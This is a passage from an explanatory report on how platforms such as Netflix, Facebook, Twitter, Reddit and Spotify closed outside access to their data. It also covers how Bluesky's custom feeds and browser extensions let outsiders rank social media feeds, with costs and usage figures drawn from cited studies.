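In August 2009, almost three years after the research became public, Netflix announced a sequel for which it planned to add demographic details about its customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, raised the risk of re-identification with Netflix that autumn. The Associated Press reported in *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010) that a lawsuit also accused Netflix of breaking a federal law that bars video rental firms from publicly sharing customers' film preferences.

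Netflix cancelled the contest in March 2010. In a letter closing the agency's investigation, Maneesha Mithal of the FTC (2010) noted that Netflix had promised to release any future dataset only to researchers who accepted contractual limits on its use.

Privacy seems to have been the real reason Netflix cancelled its second contest. Netflix had wanted to run it, and its main commercial interest in dropping it was to avoid a court case. A writer for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, in *Netflix Cancels the Netflix Prize 2*, called the decision very responsible. But Narayanan and Shmatikov, in *An open letter to Netflix from the authors of the de-anonymization paper* (2010), called it a sad day and said they had expected Netflix to change the contest's design, for instance by including only customers who opted in. An opt-in contest would have been fairer to subscribers,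 although volunteers' tastes may differ from everyone else's.

In 2014 Netflix also shut down its public API, which outside developers had used to build apps that searched its catalogue. That decision had little to do with anonymous ratings.

### Facebook lets users give away their friends' data

Facebook launched its Graph API in April 2010. When a user installed an outside app, Facebook asked for permission to share the user's data with it. By agreeing, the user also released data about their friends, who had not installed the app and did not see the request. The Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists some thirty kinds of friends' data that developers could collect, including birthdays, photos, work histories and likes.

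Friends could opt out, but only on a settings page about apps, which people who didn't use apps had little reason to visit. Very few people changed the setting. Someone who had limited a post to "Friends" could easily assume that no company would see it. Facebook generally did not vet developers, who got access by ticking a box to accept its rules.

Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, used this API to collect data for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), Kogan's app offered Americans a few dollars in 2014 to answer a survey and share their Facebook data. Half of them refused at first, so the app added a promise not to download names or other identifying information. The promise was false because the app collected their Facebook IDs.

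Between 250,000 and 270,000 people took part, and through them the app collected data on 50 to 65 million friends, roughly 185 to 260 for each participant. Kogan trained an algorithm on the participants' survey answers and likes, then used it to estimate the personalities of friends who had not taken the survey. The project matched the results to US voter records. It cost a little over $500,000, about a cent for each person whose data was collected.

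Facebook later estimated that at most 87 million people were affected, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. By any of these estimates, more than 99% of the people in the dataset had never used the app.

Like a recommender, Kogan's algorithm predicted something about a person from what they had liked. This similarity makes it difficult to open such data to outside rankers without also opening it to people who want to build profiles for other purposes. A platform can forbid such profiling, but it can't see what outsiders do with the data on their own computers.

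### What Facebook closed, and for whom

By August 2013, well before the scandal, Facebook had decided to end apps' access to friends' data. An internal document in the Department of Justice complaint gave the good reason that users should not "act as a proxy to access personal information" about friends who had shown no interest in an app. Facebook announced the change in April 2014 but gave existing apps another year. The best-known misuse of the API took place after this announcement, through Kogan's app, which was one of those given the extra year. Its continued access was part of its appeal to Cambridge Analytica.

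Press reports in December 2015 led Facebook to demand that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data. Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified that they had done so, but the FTC alleged in 2019 that some people still had the data or models built from it. The US securities regulator (SEC, 2019) accused Facebook of telling investors until March 2018 that misuse was only a possibility, when it had known about this case for over two years.

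After the Cambridge Analytica scandal made headlines in 2018, Facebook restricted access to much more user data. Apps would now need Facebook's approval to access likes, photos, posts, videos, events and groups, among other data, according to MLex's *Facebook increases estimate for impact of Cambridge Analytica breach, announces privacy changes* (2018). In 2019 the FTC obtained a $5 billion penalty and a 20-year order that imposed new privacy duties on the company.

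So the privacy reason was sound, but Facebook did not apply it evenly. In 2013 it considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising with Facebook, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data, although ad spending has no bearing on the privacy of users' friends. It also kept friends' data available to more than two dozen developers after the general closure in 2015, in a few cases until June 2018.

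Competition was another reason for closing access. When Twitter launched the video app Vine in January 2013, Facebook cut off the feature that let Vine users find their Facebook friends. Mark Zuckerberg approved this the same day, as Robertson (2018) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg personally approved cutting off Vine's friend-finding feature*. The evidence was in documents from an app developer's lawsuit, and a UK parliamentary committee had obtained and published them.

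The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee also found an email from November 2013 about managing 5,200 apps with special access. *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (2019), its report, quotes the standard contract for such apps, under which Facebook could end access "for convenience at any time", so even a favoured developer had no assurance of keeping the data.

The FTC's antitrust case against Facebook relied partly on its refusal to give competitors API access. In June 2021 a federal judge rejected that part of the case, ruling that a general policy of refusing access was not illegal and that the specific refusals, such as the one against Vine, were too old to challenge. In the United States, a ranking company that loses access therefore can't count on antitrust law to restore it.

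### Twitter and Reddit put a price on reading

Privacy was less of a factor at Twitter, where most posts were public. Outside apps had helped the service grow. Tweetbot and Twitterrific let people read posts in chronological order and apply their own filters instead of accepting Twitter's ranking. This made them closer to middleware than anything on Facebook.

Twitter began to restrict third-party apps for using its service in 2012, when it required new ones to get its permission to exceed 100,000 users. In January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it cut off the main apps without warning. It first said it was enforcing old rules but didn't name any. Two days later it added a rule against products that substitute for its own app.

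Twitter then ended free reading of posts through its API. Musk said that scammers and bots were abusing free access, and that charging about $100 a month, with identity checks, would deter them. This is a reasonable argument for charging people to post, but a program that only reads posts doesn't send spam. The $100 plan let a developer read 10,000 posts a month, less than two seconds' worth at Twitter's rate of 5,800 posts a second.

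For larger volumes, Wired reported in March 2023 that the cheapest package cost $42,000 a month for 50 million posts. If users write 500 million posts a day, a company that wanted all of them would need 300 such packages:

15,000 million posts a month ÷ 50 million = 300

300 × $42,000 × 12 months = about $151 million a year

This bill would raise the number of subscribers the imaginary ranking company in the previous section needs to break even from 176,000 to 4.6 million. Twitter began charging such high prices for its data just as language models made it cheap to read half a billion posts a day. The company might lower the bill by negotiating a discount or ranking only part of the network.

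Twitter had a commercial interest in restricting access, because the outside apps did not show its advertisements and posts had become valuable for training AI models. Musk's AI company, xAI, bought Twitter, now called X, in March 2025, and three months later X banned the use of its posts to train large AI models. X has also begun to replace monthly plans for data access with charges per use. European law gives researchers some help in getting public data from X, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. X's duty to give researchers access does not extend to companies that want to offer a rival feed.

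Reddit, a network of discussion forums, was more open about money. In 2023 it announced a price of 24 cents per 1,000 API requests. Christian Selig, who made a popular reading app called Apollo, calculated what this meant for the 7 billion requests his app made each month:

7 billion ÷ 1,000 × $0.24 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year

That was around $2.50 a month for an average Apollo user, which Selig estimated was 20 times what Reddit earned from a typical user. He learned the price a month before he had to start paying it, and he closed the app. Thousands of forums shut temporarily in protest, but Reddit did not change the price.

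Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, argued reasonably that Reddit should not give valuable data to the world's largest companies for nothing, and Google soon agreed to pay a reported $60 million a year for access. But Reddit could have charged AI companies and still offered a lower price to apps like Apollo, whose users were people reading Reddit. It was able to exempt some apps for disabled users. Since late 2025, new developers have also needed Reddit's approval.

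### Spotify closes its knowledge of songs

Spotify's API let outside developers request recommendations, related artists, and a song's tempo, key, energy and "danceability". On 27 November 2024, Spotify announced in *Introducing some changes to our Web API* (2024) that, from that day, new apps could no longer get any of this data, Spotify's own playlists or 30-second previews. Spotify has tightened the API's terms several times since.

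| Date | Change | Who escaped it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | New apps lose recommendations, related artists, song analysis, previews and Spotify's own playlists | Apps that already had "extended" access and used these features |
| May 2025 | Extended access is only for organisations with established services | Apps that already had it |
| February 2026 | Small apps need a paying Spotify subscriber as owner and may add no more than five users; new ones also lose song popularity, new releases and artists' top tracks | Apps with extended access |
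| March 2026 | The limits on owners and users reach existing small apps, but Spotify postpones their loss of endpoints | Apps with extended access |
| July 2026 | A developer may have 25 small apps instead of one, with a shared limit on requests | |

Under Spotify's 2026 rules, described in *Quota modes*, an app needs at least 250,000 monthly users to get extended access, but without extended access it can have only five. Headphonesty's *Spotify Just Killed Thousands of Third-Party Music Apps* (2026) calls this a catch-22. A company could still qualify by building its audience elsewhere, for example with a fitness app that later adds Spotify, but a startup whose whole product is a better way to find music on Spotify has no obvious way to do so.

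Spotify's *Update on Developer Access and Platform Security* (2026) says small apps are for learning and personal projects, and warns developers not to rely on them to build a business.

The closure affected tools that suggested songs for DJs, runners or particular moods. One developer, quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Are Spotify's changes to third-party developer access meant to combat AI scraping?*, lost months of work when the playlist app he or she was still writing stopped working. Researchers also lost a common tool. *Adopting State-of-the-Art Pretrained Audio Representations for Music Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that Spotify never disclosed its formulas for the song descriptions, so nobody can calculate the same values for other recordings.

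Outsiders can still build music discovery tools on a small scale, but it takes more work. *Enhancing Music Recommendation with User Mood Input* (2026) describes a recommender that gets a listener's favourite tracks from Spotify, gets similar songs from the music site Last.fm, and then searches Spotify for each result, because the two services use different song IDs. A third service, ReccoBeats, supplies the mood and energy of each track, so the project now depends on three companies' willingness to share data instead of one's.

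Little of the 2024 closure concerned listeners' privacy. Spotify mainly closed access to information about songs, and listeners can still let an app see their most-played tracks, which are personal data. Spotify cited security, but its announcement did not describe a threat.

Some developers suspected that Spotify wanted to protect its own new features, such as an AI DJ and a tool that makes playlists from written requests. Others thought it wanted to keep the data from companies training AI models. Universal Music had asked Spotify in 2023 to stop such companies from copying its songs, and Spotify depends on licences from labels like Universal. Both commercial motives are plausible, but unlike with Facebook, no internal documents have become public that show Spotify's reasons.

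### The case for closing

Defenders of these closures have a strong case where outsiders received private data about people who never agreed to share it. People whose friends used Facebook apps had no real say, and neither did Netflix's subscribers. Platforms also can't be sure that every copy has been deleted. Facebook could ask for a certificate of deletion, but it couldn't check every hard drive. Opening an API for private data to anybody who ticked a box was therefore probably a mistake from the beginning.

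Vetting applicants is the obvious alternative, but it costs money and many fail. Spotify's *Updating the Criteria for Web API Extended Access* (2025) reported that over 95% of applications fell short of basic standards for security, privacy or licensing. Outsiders can't check that figure, though it seems believable for a system that attracted many hobbyists. Mass copying is also a danger. In December 2025 the pirate library Anna's Archive announced that it had copied some 86 million audio files from Spotify.

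Another, simpler argument is that a company owes its rivals nothing. Platforms pay for the servers and attract the users, and if every API had to stay open permanently, companies might never open one. This could well be true of small firms that are unsure whether to experiment, but it is less persuasive for the largest platforms, which have mostly closed their APIs anyway.

Privacy is a better argument for limiting access than for ending it. Netflix, for example, promised the FTC that it would share data only with researchers under contract. A platform could also run outsiders' programs on its own servers, which would avoid handing over copies of the data. Privacy can't justify Facebook's $250,000 test or Spotify's removal of data on a song's tempo. The cost of running servers doesn't justify whatever price a platform chooses, but Twitter and Reddit didn't have to show anyone their costs.

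### Building on access that can end

Outside developers were most secure when they made the platform more useful without replacing any part of it. Facebook disabled the friend-finding feature in Vine, a competitor, on the day Vine launched. Twitter's 2023 rule openly targeted substitutes for its own app. A company that ranks a platform's feed is such a substitute by design, so it should expect worse treatment than a game or a fitness app.

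Platforms also tended to let existing apps keep their access. This helps businesses that depend on the data, but it shields them from new competitors and protects privacy poorly. Facebook gave existing apps an extra year, which kept Kogan's app running. Spotify's exemptions let established apps use recommendations and song analysis that new apps cannot get, however carefully they handle data.

Middleware that depends on voluntary access is therefore difficult to finance. A ranking company has to spend heavily before it earns anything, and its investors would want several years of access to data to get their money back. Facebook generally gave developers a year's notice of the change to friends' data, and Reddit gave them a month to prepare for its prices. Tweetbot and the new Spotify apps got no notice.

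## Bluesky's custom feeds

Bluesky is a network of short public posts, much like Twitter, except that outsiders can rank its posts without paying or asking permission. In 2023 it introduced custom feeds, which anyone can publish. Readers open these feeds in the Bluesky app, next to the company's own, while an algorithm on somebody else's server picks the posts. Hogg and colleagues saw such networks as a promising market for middleware. According to *Paper Skygest* (Greenwood and Garg, 2026), Bluesky had about 40 million accounts and over a million daily users by October 2025. It is small compared with Facebook, but large enough to show how outsiders use openly available data.

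### How a feed request works

Facebook stores the posts, runs the app and ranks the feed. Bluesky uses an open standard, AT Protocol, which divides these jobs among separate servers.

| Part | Job | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Data server | Stores a user's posts, likes and follows, and publishes every new one | Mostly Bluesky, but users can run their own |
| App | Collects posts from all data servers and displays them | Bluesky, though others can build rival apps |
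| Feed server | Picks posts and puts them in order | Anyone |
| Labeler | Attaches labels such as "spam" to posts and accounts | Anyone |

New posts and likes from across the network flow into a public stream called the firehose. A feed server can read all of it or keep only what it needs.

AT Protocol's *Write a Custom Feed*, a tutorial for developers, builds a feed of posts that mention goblins, gremlins, wizards or chaos. Suppose a reader, Ana, opens it:

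1. Ana's app asks Bluesky's main server for the feed, using the feed's address.
2. Bluesky's server looks up the address and finds out which outside server runs the feed.
3. It sends that server a request for posts, along with a signed token that proves the request comes from Ana's account.
4. The feed server returns a list of post addresses in order, without any text or pictures. In the tutorial these are the newest posts that contain one of the words.
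5. Bluesky's server fetches the posts themselves, adds names and like counts, and sends the finished page to Ana's phone.
6. When Ana scrolls to the end, the app asks for the next batch.

The feed server can therefore be very simple. The goblin feed keeps 1,000 post addresses in memory and stores no pictures. AT Protocol's general guide, *Custom Feeds*, suggests that most feeds can delete anything older than 48 hours.

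The feed's author still learns a fair amount about Ana. The token identifies her account, the requests show when she reads and roughly how far she scrolls, and the app may also send her preferred languages. Her posts, likes and follows are public, so the author can use them to build a usable profile before she has reacted to anything in the feed. The author probably doesn't get her IP address, because the request comes from Bluesky's server, not her phone.

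Daphne Keller's problem of the cousin with private photos hardly arises on Bluesky, which has no friends-only posts. It may arise if the protocol gains support for private data, which Bluesky was testing in October 2026 and planned to release by the end of the year, according to 葉 (2026) in *Bluesky推AI開發工具Attie 簡化網站遊戲創作*.

### 88,302 feeds, most of them tiny

In January 2026, Zhou, Wang and Zhang scanned 33 million Bluesky accounts and found 88,302 working feeds by 41,955 creators (*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, 2026). That is more than double the 39,639 feeds Quelle and Bovet had counted earlier (*Bluesky*, 2024). Zhou, Wang and Zhang also interviewed 24 people who make feeds and the developers of two popular feed-building tools.

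Most of them have hardly any audience:

| Likes | Number of feeds | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39,233 | 44% |
| 1–10 | about 37,800 | 43% |
| 11–100 | about 9,900 | 11% |
| 101–1,000 | about 1,200 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 121 | 0.1% |

Among the 49,069 feeds with at least one like, the median was 3 and the mean 26.9. The most popular had 50,757.

These figures use likes to estimate the number of subscribers. People normally subscribe to a feed by pinning it in the app, but the protocol doesn't reveal who has pinned or viewed a feed, so Zhou and colleagues counted the people who had liked it. Their count includes people who liked a feed in 2023 and never opened it again, and it misses daily readers who never liked it. For You, a personalised feed, had about 72,000 daily users in April 2026, more than the number of likes any feed had in January.

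To see whether anyone was paying attention, the study defined an "active consumer" as a person who has liked a feed and has also liked or replied to one of its latest 500 posts. 78.8% of the feeds had none. Over half of those had no likes at all, so by this definition they couldn't have had any. For feeds with at least one like, the share without an active consumer comes to:

(0.788 × 88,302 − 39,233) ÷ 49,069 ≈ 62%

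That is still a lot of neglected feeds, although people who only read don't show up in it.

The interviews cover a much more active part of Bluesky. Ten of the 24 creators had feeds with at least 1,000 likes. Twenty wanted to build a community, for example among fans of a board game or illustrators of children's books. They welcomed newcomers, moderated posts and settled quarrels. One compared the role to that of a librarian who keeps the noise down and gets people to put the books back. The other four mainly wanted to deliver useful posts, and creators with this aim tend to leave a feed alone once they have set it up.

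In 67.5% of Bluesky's custom feeds, none of the latest 500 posts came from the feed's creator. Zhou and colleagues read this as a sign that most creators want to provide a useful service, but the figure would be the same if creators had abandoned their feeds. One interviewee recalled making and deleting feeds for the excitement of having control.

Posts in feeds where the creator also posts had a median of 11.94 likes, replies and other interactions, compared with 1.56 in other feeds. An involved creator may make a feed livelier, but people may also post more about subjects that are already lively. Some of those likes must also have come from readers who saw the post outside the feed.

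### Why keywords win

Of the 24 creators interviewed, 23 relied on keyword matching, and a few of them also used a list of approved accounts. A keyword feed needs no data about its readers. It shows everyone the same posts, so a server can prepare the list of posts once and send it to thousands of people. Creating one takes no programming, because tools such as SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator let people set it up from a menu. Twenty-one of the creators used such a tool. Some still found it hard, because the tools use regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. One creator had got a pattern to work without quite knowing how, and changed it as little as possible afterwards.

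Keywords are a poor guide to whether a post is any good. The goblin feed, which matches the word "chaos", would pick up a complaint about chaos in parliament. Spammers attach the ten most popular hashtags to whatever they are selling, so feed creators keep blocklists or accept posts only from people they have vetted.

In *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2024) found that only 0.09% of custom feeds were personalised at the time. SkyFeed supported personalised feeds only if the developer did much of the setup by hand. A personalised feed must compute a separate list for each reader, using information about that reader.

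### The clicks that outside feeds don't get

Bluesky's own personalised feed, Discover, has better data than any outsider. A copy of the app's open-source code on Tangled, a code-sharing site, shows which of a reader's actions the app reports to which feeds:

| Action | Discover | Outside feeds that accept feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Post appears on the reader's screen | Yes | Yes |
| Like, reply, repost or quote | Yes | Yes |
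| "Show more like this" or "show less like this" | Yes | Yes |
| Share | Yes | No |
| Click on the post, its author, its reposter or its link | Yes | No |

Outside feeds used to get only the "show more" and "show less" signals. When Bluesky's developers added more signals, they explained in the code that an outsider could already infer them from public records or from the reader's requests for more posts. By the same logic, clicks remain private because outsiders can't infer them this way. One creator of a personalised feed told Zhou and colleagues that outsiders now get the same detailed data as Discover, which finally allowed "real recommendation work". That slightly overstates their access, since they still don't get clicks, but knowing which posts a reader saw and ignored is a big improvement.

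Most reactions on social media are silent, which gives Bluesky's own feed, Discover, an advantage over outside feeds. If someone opens every article about housing but never likes anything, Discover gets a clear sign of their interest. An outside feed learns only that the articles appeared on their screen, along with hundreds of other posts. Bluesky's *app.bsky.feed.sendInteractions* also reports reactions only to the feed that supplied the post, so a new outside feed can look up a user's public likes but not what they skipped in Discover last week.

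Bluesky could close the gap by sharing clicks too. One of the two tool developers in the study would rather nobody collected this data, and worried that feeds would one day use it for personalised advertising. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving creators anonymous totals, such as how many readers clicked on each post. Totals would help creators see which posts do well, but a recommender couldn't use them to learn what an individual reader likes. Letting each reader decide which feeds may see their clicks seems better for personalisation. A comment in the app's code mentions plans for a permissions system.

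### Two personalised feeds that work anyway

For You gets by mostly on public likes. It finds posts the reader has liked, finds other people who liked the same posts, and shows what else those people have liked recently. The For You test page lets anyone try the method on a Bluesky account and change its settings. One setting penalises posts that are popular with everybody:

adjusted score = score ÷ popularity^p

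Suppose popularity is a post's number of likes. A post with 10,000 likes starts with a score of 50, and one with 100 likes starts with 10. With p = 0, there is no penalty, so the first post ranks higher. With p = 0.5, the first post's score becomes 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 and the second's becomes 10 ÷ 10 = 1, so the second ranks higher.

The feed's pseudonymous developer runs it from a gaming computer in a living room. In *Serving the For You feed*, Spacecowboy puts the monthly cost at about $20 for electricity, $7 for a small rented server and $3 for domain names. With 72,000 daily users, that is half a cent per user per year. The computer could handle three times its current number of users, and perhaps 30 times as many with settings that use less computing power but slightly lower the quality. That would cover the roughly one million people who like something on Bluesky on a typical day.

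The hypothetical company described earlier, which ranked posts on an X-like platform, had to spend $2 million a year on receiving and indexing them. The comparison favors For You because Bluesky is a much smaller network, the algorithm doesn't need to process the content of posts, and Spacecowboy works unpaid. Still, it suggests that computing is a minor obstacle once the data are freely available, at least on a text network of this size.

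Spacecowboy can also run experiments that researchers could otherwise do only with a platform's cooperation. In one test lasting over a month, a new version of the algorithm got 5.7% more "show more" clicks and 5.2% fewer "show less" clicks than the old one.

Paper Skygest, which Greenwood and Garg run at Cornell Tech, uses follows instead of likes. It shows posts about research papers from the accounts a reader follows, newest first. Between March and September 2025 it averaged 1,029 users a day, nearly all of whom had heard about it from other users. About half of those who got past the research notices shown on their first five visits stopped using it within about a week. The rest were using it almost as often after 16 weeks as in the second week.

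Neither feed solves the cold-start problem for a new user who follows three people and has liked nothing. For You has no likes to match, and Paper Skygest has few followed accounts to draw on.

### Hobbyists and their bills

Volunteers do most of the work of running custom feeds. Besides choosing keywords and blocking spammers, many have to advertise their feeds themselves. One had sent thousands of messages to people who posted about the same fandom, and admitted that this couldn't go on.

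Few creators have tried to earn money, and the sums are small. The best example in Zhou and colleagues is one of Bluesky's largest news feeds. Its creator sells ads through Graze's marketplace, approves each one and limits them to about 2% of posts. The ads brought in $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, and the creator gave away about half. The feed has more than 10,000 likes, so it earned less than 30 cents per like. The imaginary ranking company would lose money at that rate, since it spends $2 per user on ranking and support alone.

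Most feed creators could charge little or nothing because, as one of them pointed out, anyone can copy a simple hashtag feed and offer it without advertisements. Some also think it's wrong to profit from a feed of other people's artwork, while others see nothing wrong with asking for a couple of dollars, especially as the advertisers tend to be self-published authors and other small creators who pay around $20.

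The developers of feed-building tools have larger bills. Bluesky Feed Creator charges for advanced features and inserts an advertisement for itself after every 100 posts. The developer of a free tool that hosts thousands of feeds told Zhou and colleagues that about 150 sponsors used to cover most of the server costs, and that Bluesky had once contributed $1,000. Usage then jumped around the US elections, and donations did not keep up. SkyFeed's developer wrote publicly in March 2026 that the service was struggling. By April, the competing services Graze, SkyFeed and Bluesky Feed Creator were raising money together. Spacecowboy, who turns down donations, asked readers to support those services instead.

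Donations seem to work best where a feed belongs to a committed community. Blacksky began as a set of feeds for Black users and now also runs its own moderation service and part of the network's infrastructure. The project wrote on New Public that well over 2 million people had used its feeds and moderation, and that it had spent nothing on marketing. On its fundraising page, it thanks nearly 700 donors, a number it had already announced when it set up a company. That is about one donor for every 3,000 users, which would be a very poor rate for a business but is apparently enough to keep the project going.

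### New middlemen

Bluesky opened feed ranking to everybody, but a few services came to host almost all custom feeds. The largest, SkyFeed, began as one German developer's project. Balduf and colleagues found that by 2024 it hosted 85.86% of all custom feeds, and that the three largest hosts together had 95.8%.

SkyFeed's current share is less certain. Its developer wrote in March 2026 that it still hosted more feeds than anyone else, but didn't give a percentage. Graze has probably become more popular among people who put effort into their feeds. Of the 21 interviewed creators who used a tool, ten used Graze, seven SkyFeed and four Bluesky Feed Creator. These creators aren't a random sample, and SkyFeed presumably still hosts thousands of forgotten feeds. Graze says it has delivered feeds to 5 million readers, but this is a running total and doesn't show how many came back.

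The tools determine which features most creators can have, but a creator can switch tools without losing readers. The record that declares a feed sits in its creator's own account and points to the server that runs it, so the creator can rebuild the feed elsewhere and change the pointer. Some of the interviewees had switched tools, whereas an app developer whom Facebook cut off had no alternative to switch to.

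The bigger danger is probably a host shutting down. If SkyFeed closed, a large share of Bluesky's feeds would stop working until their creators moved them, and many creators have lost interest.

Feed creators also have some power, and nobody checks how they use it. One turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned. Another worried that someone could quietly buy a popular feed and fill it with propaganda. Publishing each feed's rules would let readers notice such changes, but spammers would also learn which words to use. Zhou and colleagues propose showing readers sample posts that a feed includes and excludes. That seems sensible for keyword feeds, though it wouldn't reveal much about a feed that differs for every reader.

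### What most people still read

Bluesky itself remains far more powerful than any tool. In 2024 its servers held 98.9% of users' data. It also designs the app that nearly everyone uses, so it controls whether that app shows newcomers that custom feeds exist.

Views are private, so nobody outside Bluesky can say exactly how much reading happens in Discover. In April 2026, the rival feed For You had 72,000 daily users, while about a million people liked something on Bluesky each day. Because some people read without liking anything, For You reached at most about 7% of daily users. The rest read Discover, the chronological feed of accounts they follow, or smaller custom feeds. For You has since become the most-liked custom feed.

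Bluesky is partly responsible for this. Seven of the interviewed creators wanted it to help people find feeds. One complained that the app's feed directory still listed the same top feeds as two years earlier, all in English and many about the United States. Greenwood and Garg write that Bluesky encourages people to pin custom feeds, but they don't think its discovery tools brought them many users.

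For You, the favourite outside feed, is personalised and learns from likes, much like the feeds on big platforms. Readers mostly preferred it to feeds of cat pictures, peer-reviewed science or posts from people who rarely post. It still differs from a platform's feed in ways that matter to supporters of middleware. Its method is public, it carries no advertising, and readers who dislike it can switch without losing their connections.

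### Labels

Third-party labels come closest to the lighter plan that the Stanford group settled on in 2021. Readers who subscribe to a labeler, such as one that tags AI-generated images, can have the app hide the tagged posts or put a warning in front of them. The posts stay up for everyone else.

Labelers played a much smaller part than feeds in 2024, according to Balduf and colleagues. Nobody had made a tool like SkyFeed for labelers, so running one required programming. The creator of a feed for medical professionals wanted a labeler to flag misinformation and harassment, but had to ask others to write the code.

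Labels have proved useful to feed creators. The creator of an art feed that bans AI-generated pictures can subscribe to a labeler that looks for them and filter out whatever it labels, rather than judge every image. One labeler can serve many feeds. This is a modest working example of the shared fact-finding that Keller suggested. Her worry about uniform judgments also applies, because a mistaken label removes a picture from every feed that relies on that labeler.

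### Attie, the AI feed builder

In March 2026 Bluesky unveiled Attie, an app that builds feeds from written requests. Jay Graber had stepped down as chief executive to develop it, and it ran on Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky’s new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). A user could ask, for example, for electronic music from the accounts they followed, and Attie would write the algorithm. Access was by invitation only.

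Many Bluesky users hated Attie, the platform's AI tool. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, thought the critics were the vast majority, though angry replies are a poor measure of opinion. Bluesky seems to have noticed the criticism. When it expanded Attie in October, it preferred to advertise the new version on X rather than to its own users, according to heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026).

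Attie has also become less focused on feeds. In July it gained a research mode for exploring trends and communities. Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026) linked this addition to Bluesky's slowing growth and search for revenue. The October version makes websites, games and quizzes that people can publish directly to Bluesky. In September, Zhou and colleagues described Attie as a beta product that people couldn't reach from the main Bluesky app.

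A good AI builder would let creators who struggle with regular expressions describe the feed they want, and a language model can distinguish posts about wizards from posts that call a financier a "wizard". But that wouldn't give outside feeds any clicks or help readers find them. Rose Wang, Bluesky's chief operating officer, made a similar point about apps in October when she said the key question was who would use what people build, as 葉 reported. Attie might also put pressure on SkyFeed and Graze, which can hardly compete with a free tool from the company that owns the main app.

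### Does it work, or do few people want it?

Supporters of middleware can say that Bluesky has answered doubts about whether enough people would build it. Once the data were open, tens of thousands of people built feeds, and no regulator had to set a price or vet anyone. The best outside feeds serve large audiences on tiny budgets. On this view, a lack of access to data held middleware back on Facebook and Twitter.

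Sceptics can argue that few people use custom feeds. Nearly half of the feeds have no likes, and even the most popular one reached fewer than one in ten daily users in April. Demand on Facebook would probably be weaker still, because Bluesky attracted people who were unhappy with other platforms' algorithms. Custom feeds haven't prevented a decline in use either. Bluesky had 47 million accounts in October 2026, but activity had fallen and some users had gone back to X. That fits the idea that people stay on a network more for their friends and audiences than for its ranking.

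The empty feeds are the weakest part of the sceptics' case. Publishing a feed is free, and most blogs and podcasts have few followers too. A reader needs only a few good feeds, so the better test is whether the 121 most popular ones include some worth having.

The share of readers is stronger evidence, but it reflects more than demand. Bluesky gives custom feeds little help in the app, keeps click data for Discover and leaves creators to do their own marketing. Some people who found a feed that suited them, such as the regular users of Paper Skygest, kept it for months. Zhou and colleagues interviewed creators, not readers, so their study doesn't show how many people decided against custom feeds and how many never knew they existed.

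The first reading seems right about supply, at least for text and for people willing to work for free. Most readers currently seem to treat an outside feed as a supplement to the default rather than a replacement. Bluesky could test how much of that is preference by letting a random half of its new users choose among Discover, For You and a few other feeds at sign-up, then checking a month later which feeds they still open.

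## Ranking on the user's own device: browser extensions and AI agents

X and Facebook don't offer custom feeds like Bluesky's, and a small ranking company can't get their posts through an API at a price it can afford. But the posts still have to reach the user's computer, and software there can rearrange them before they appear on the screen. The usual tool is a browser extension, an add-on program like an ad blocker, which the user can install without the platform's permission.

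### How an extension reorders a feed

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), by Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, is a practical guide to the method. On X it works like this:

1. The user opens X in a desktop browser, and the page asks X's server for posts. The server sends about 35.
2. The extension has already altered the browser function that the page uses for such requests. It therefore receives the posts first and makes the page wait.
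3. It picks out the posts that matter for its purpose, such as political ones, and passes them to a scoring program.
4. The scoring program, which may be anything from a list of keywords to a large language model, gives each post a score.
5. The extension puts the posts in a new order and hands them to the page, which displays them as if X had sent them that way.
6. As the user scrolls, the page asks for more posts and the extension repeats the process.

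In a large experiment, ranking the feed with a language model added about three seconds when a user first opened it. Later batches loaded in the background while people read, so they rarely noticed further delay. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay.

Scoring is cheap because the software only has to read what one person is about to see. The participants looked at an average of 158 posts a day. With the prices assumed earlier for the imaginary ranking company (60 tokens a post, 10 cents per million tokens), a year's reading costs:

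158 × 60 × 365 = 3.5 million tokens, or about 35 cents per user

The instructions to the model and the posts that load but never get read would add to this. Still, the company could save most of the $2 million a year it spent copying and indexing the whole network.

An extension can also record clicks and time spent, which gives it some data that an outside feed on Bluesky lacks. However, it also handles friends' private posts. If it sends them to a server for scoring, the photos of Keller's cousin are again held by a company she never chose. Scoring posts on the user's own computer avoids this, but the largest language models don't fit on one.

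### The posts that never arrive

An extension can easily push posts down by holding them back and inserting them later, but moving good posts up is harder because the platform may not have sent any.

Suppose X chooses from 2,000 posts for a feed, and 20 of them are about gardening, the user's favourite subject. A ranker with access to all 2,000 could put those 20 first. If X selects posts without regard to subject, a batch of 35 will contain 0.35 gardening posts on average, or about one in every three batches. The median participant in the X experiment saw 94 posts a day, which would include about one gardening post. An extension could move that post to the top, but it wouldn't have access to the other 19.

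The platform's selection is not neutral either. If it favours posts that attract reactions, the extension may have only such posts to choose from. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people ranked their X feeds by personal values, for example with sliders that ran from −1 to 1, but they could rank only posts that had already passed X's own engagement filter. The researchers left engagement out of their formula for this reason.

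An extension can get more posts to choose from by simulating scrolling to collect more batches, but the platform still selects what is in them. It can also watch a list of promising accounts, which may require expensive data access, or use posts from other users' feeds, which can expose private posts.

### Less hostility on X for a week

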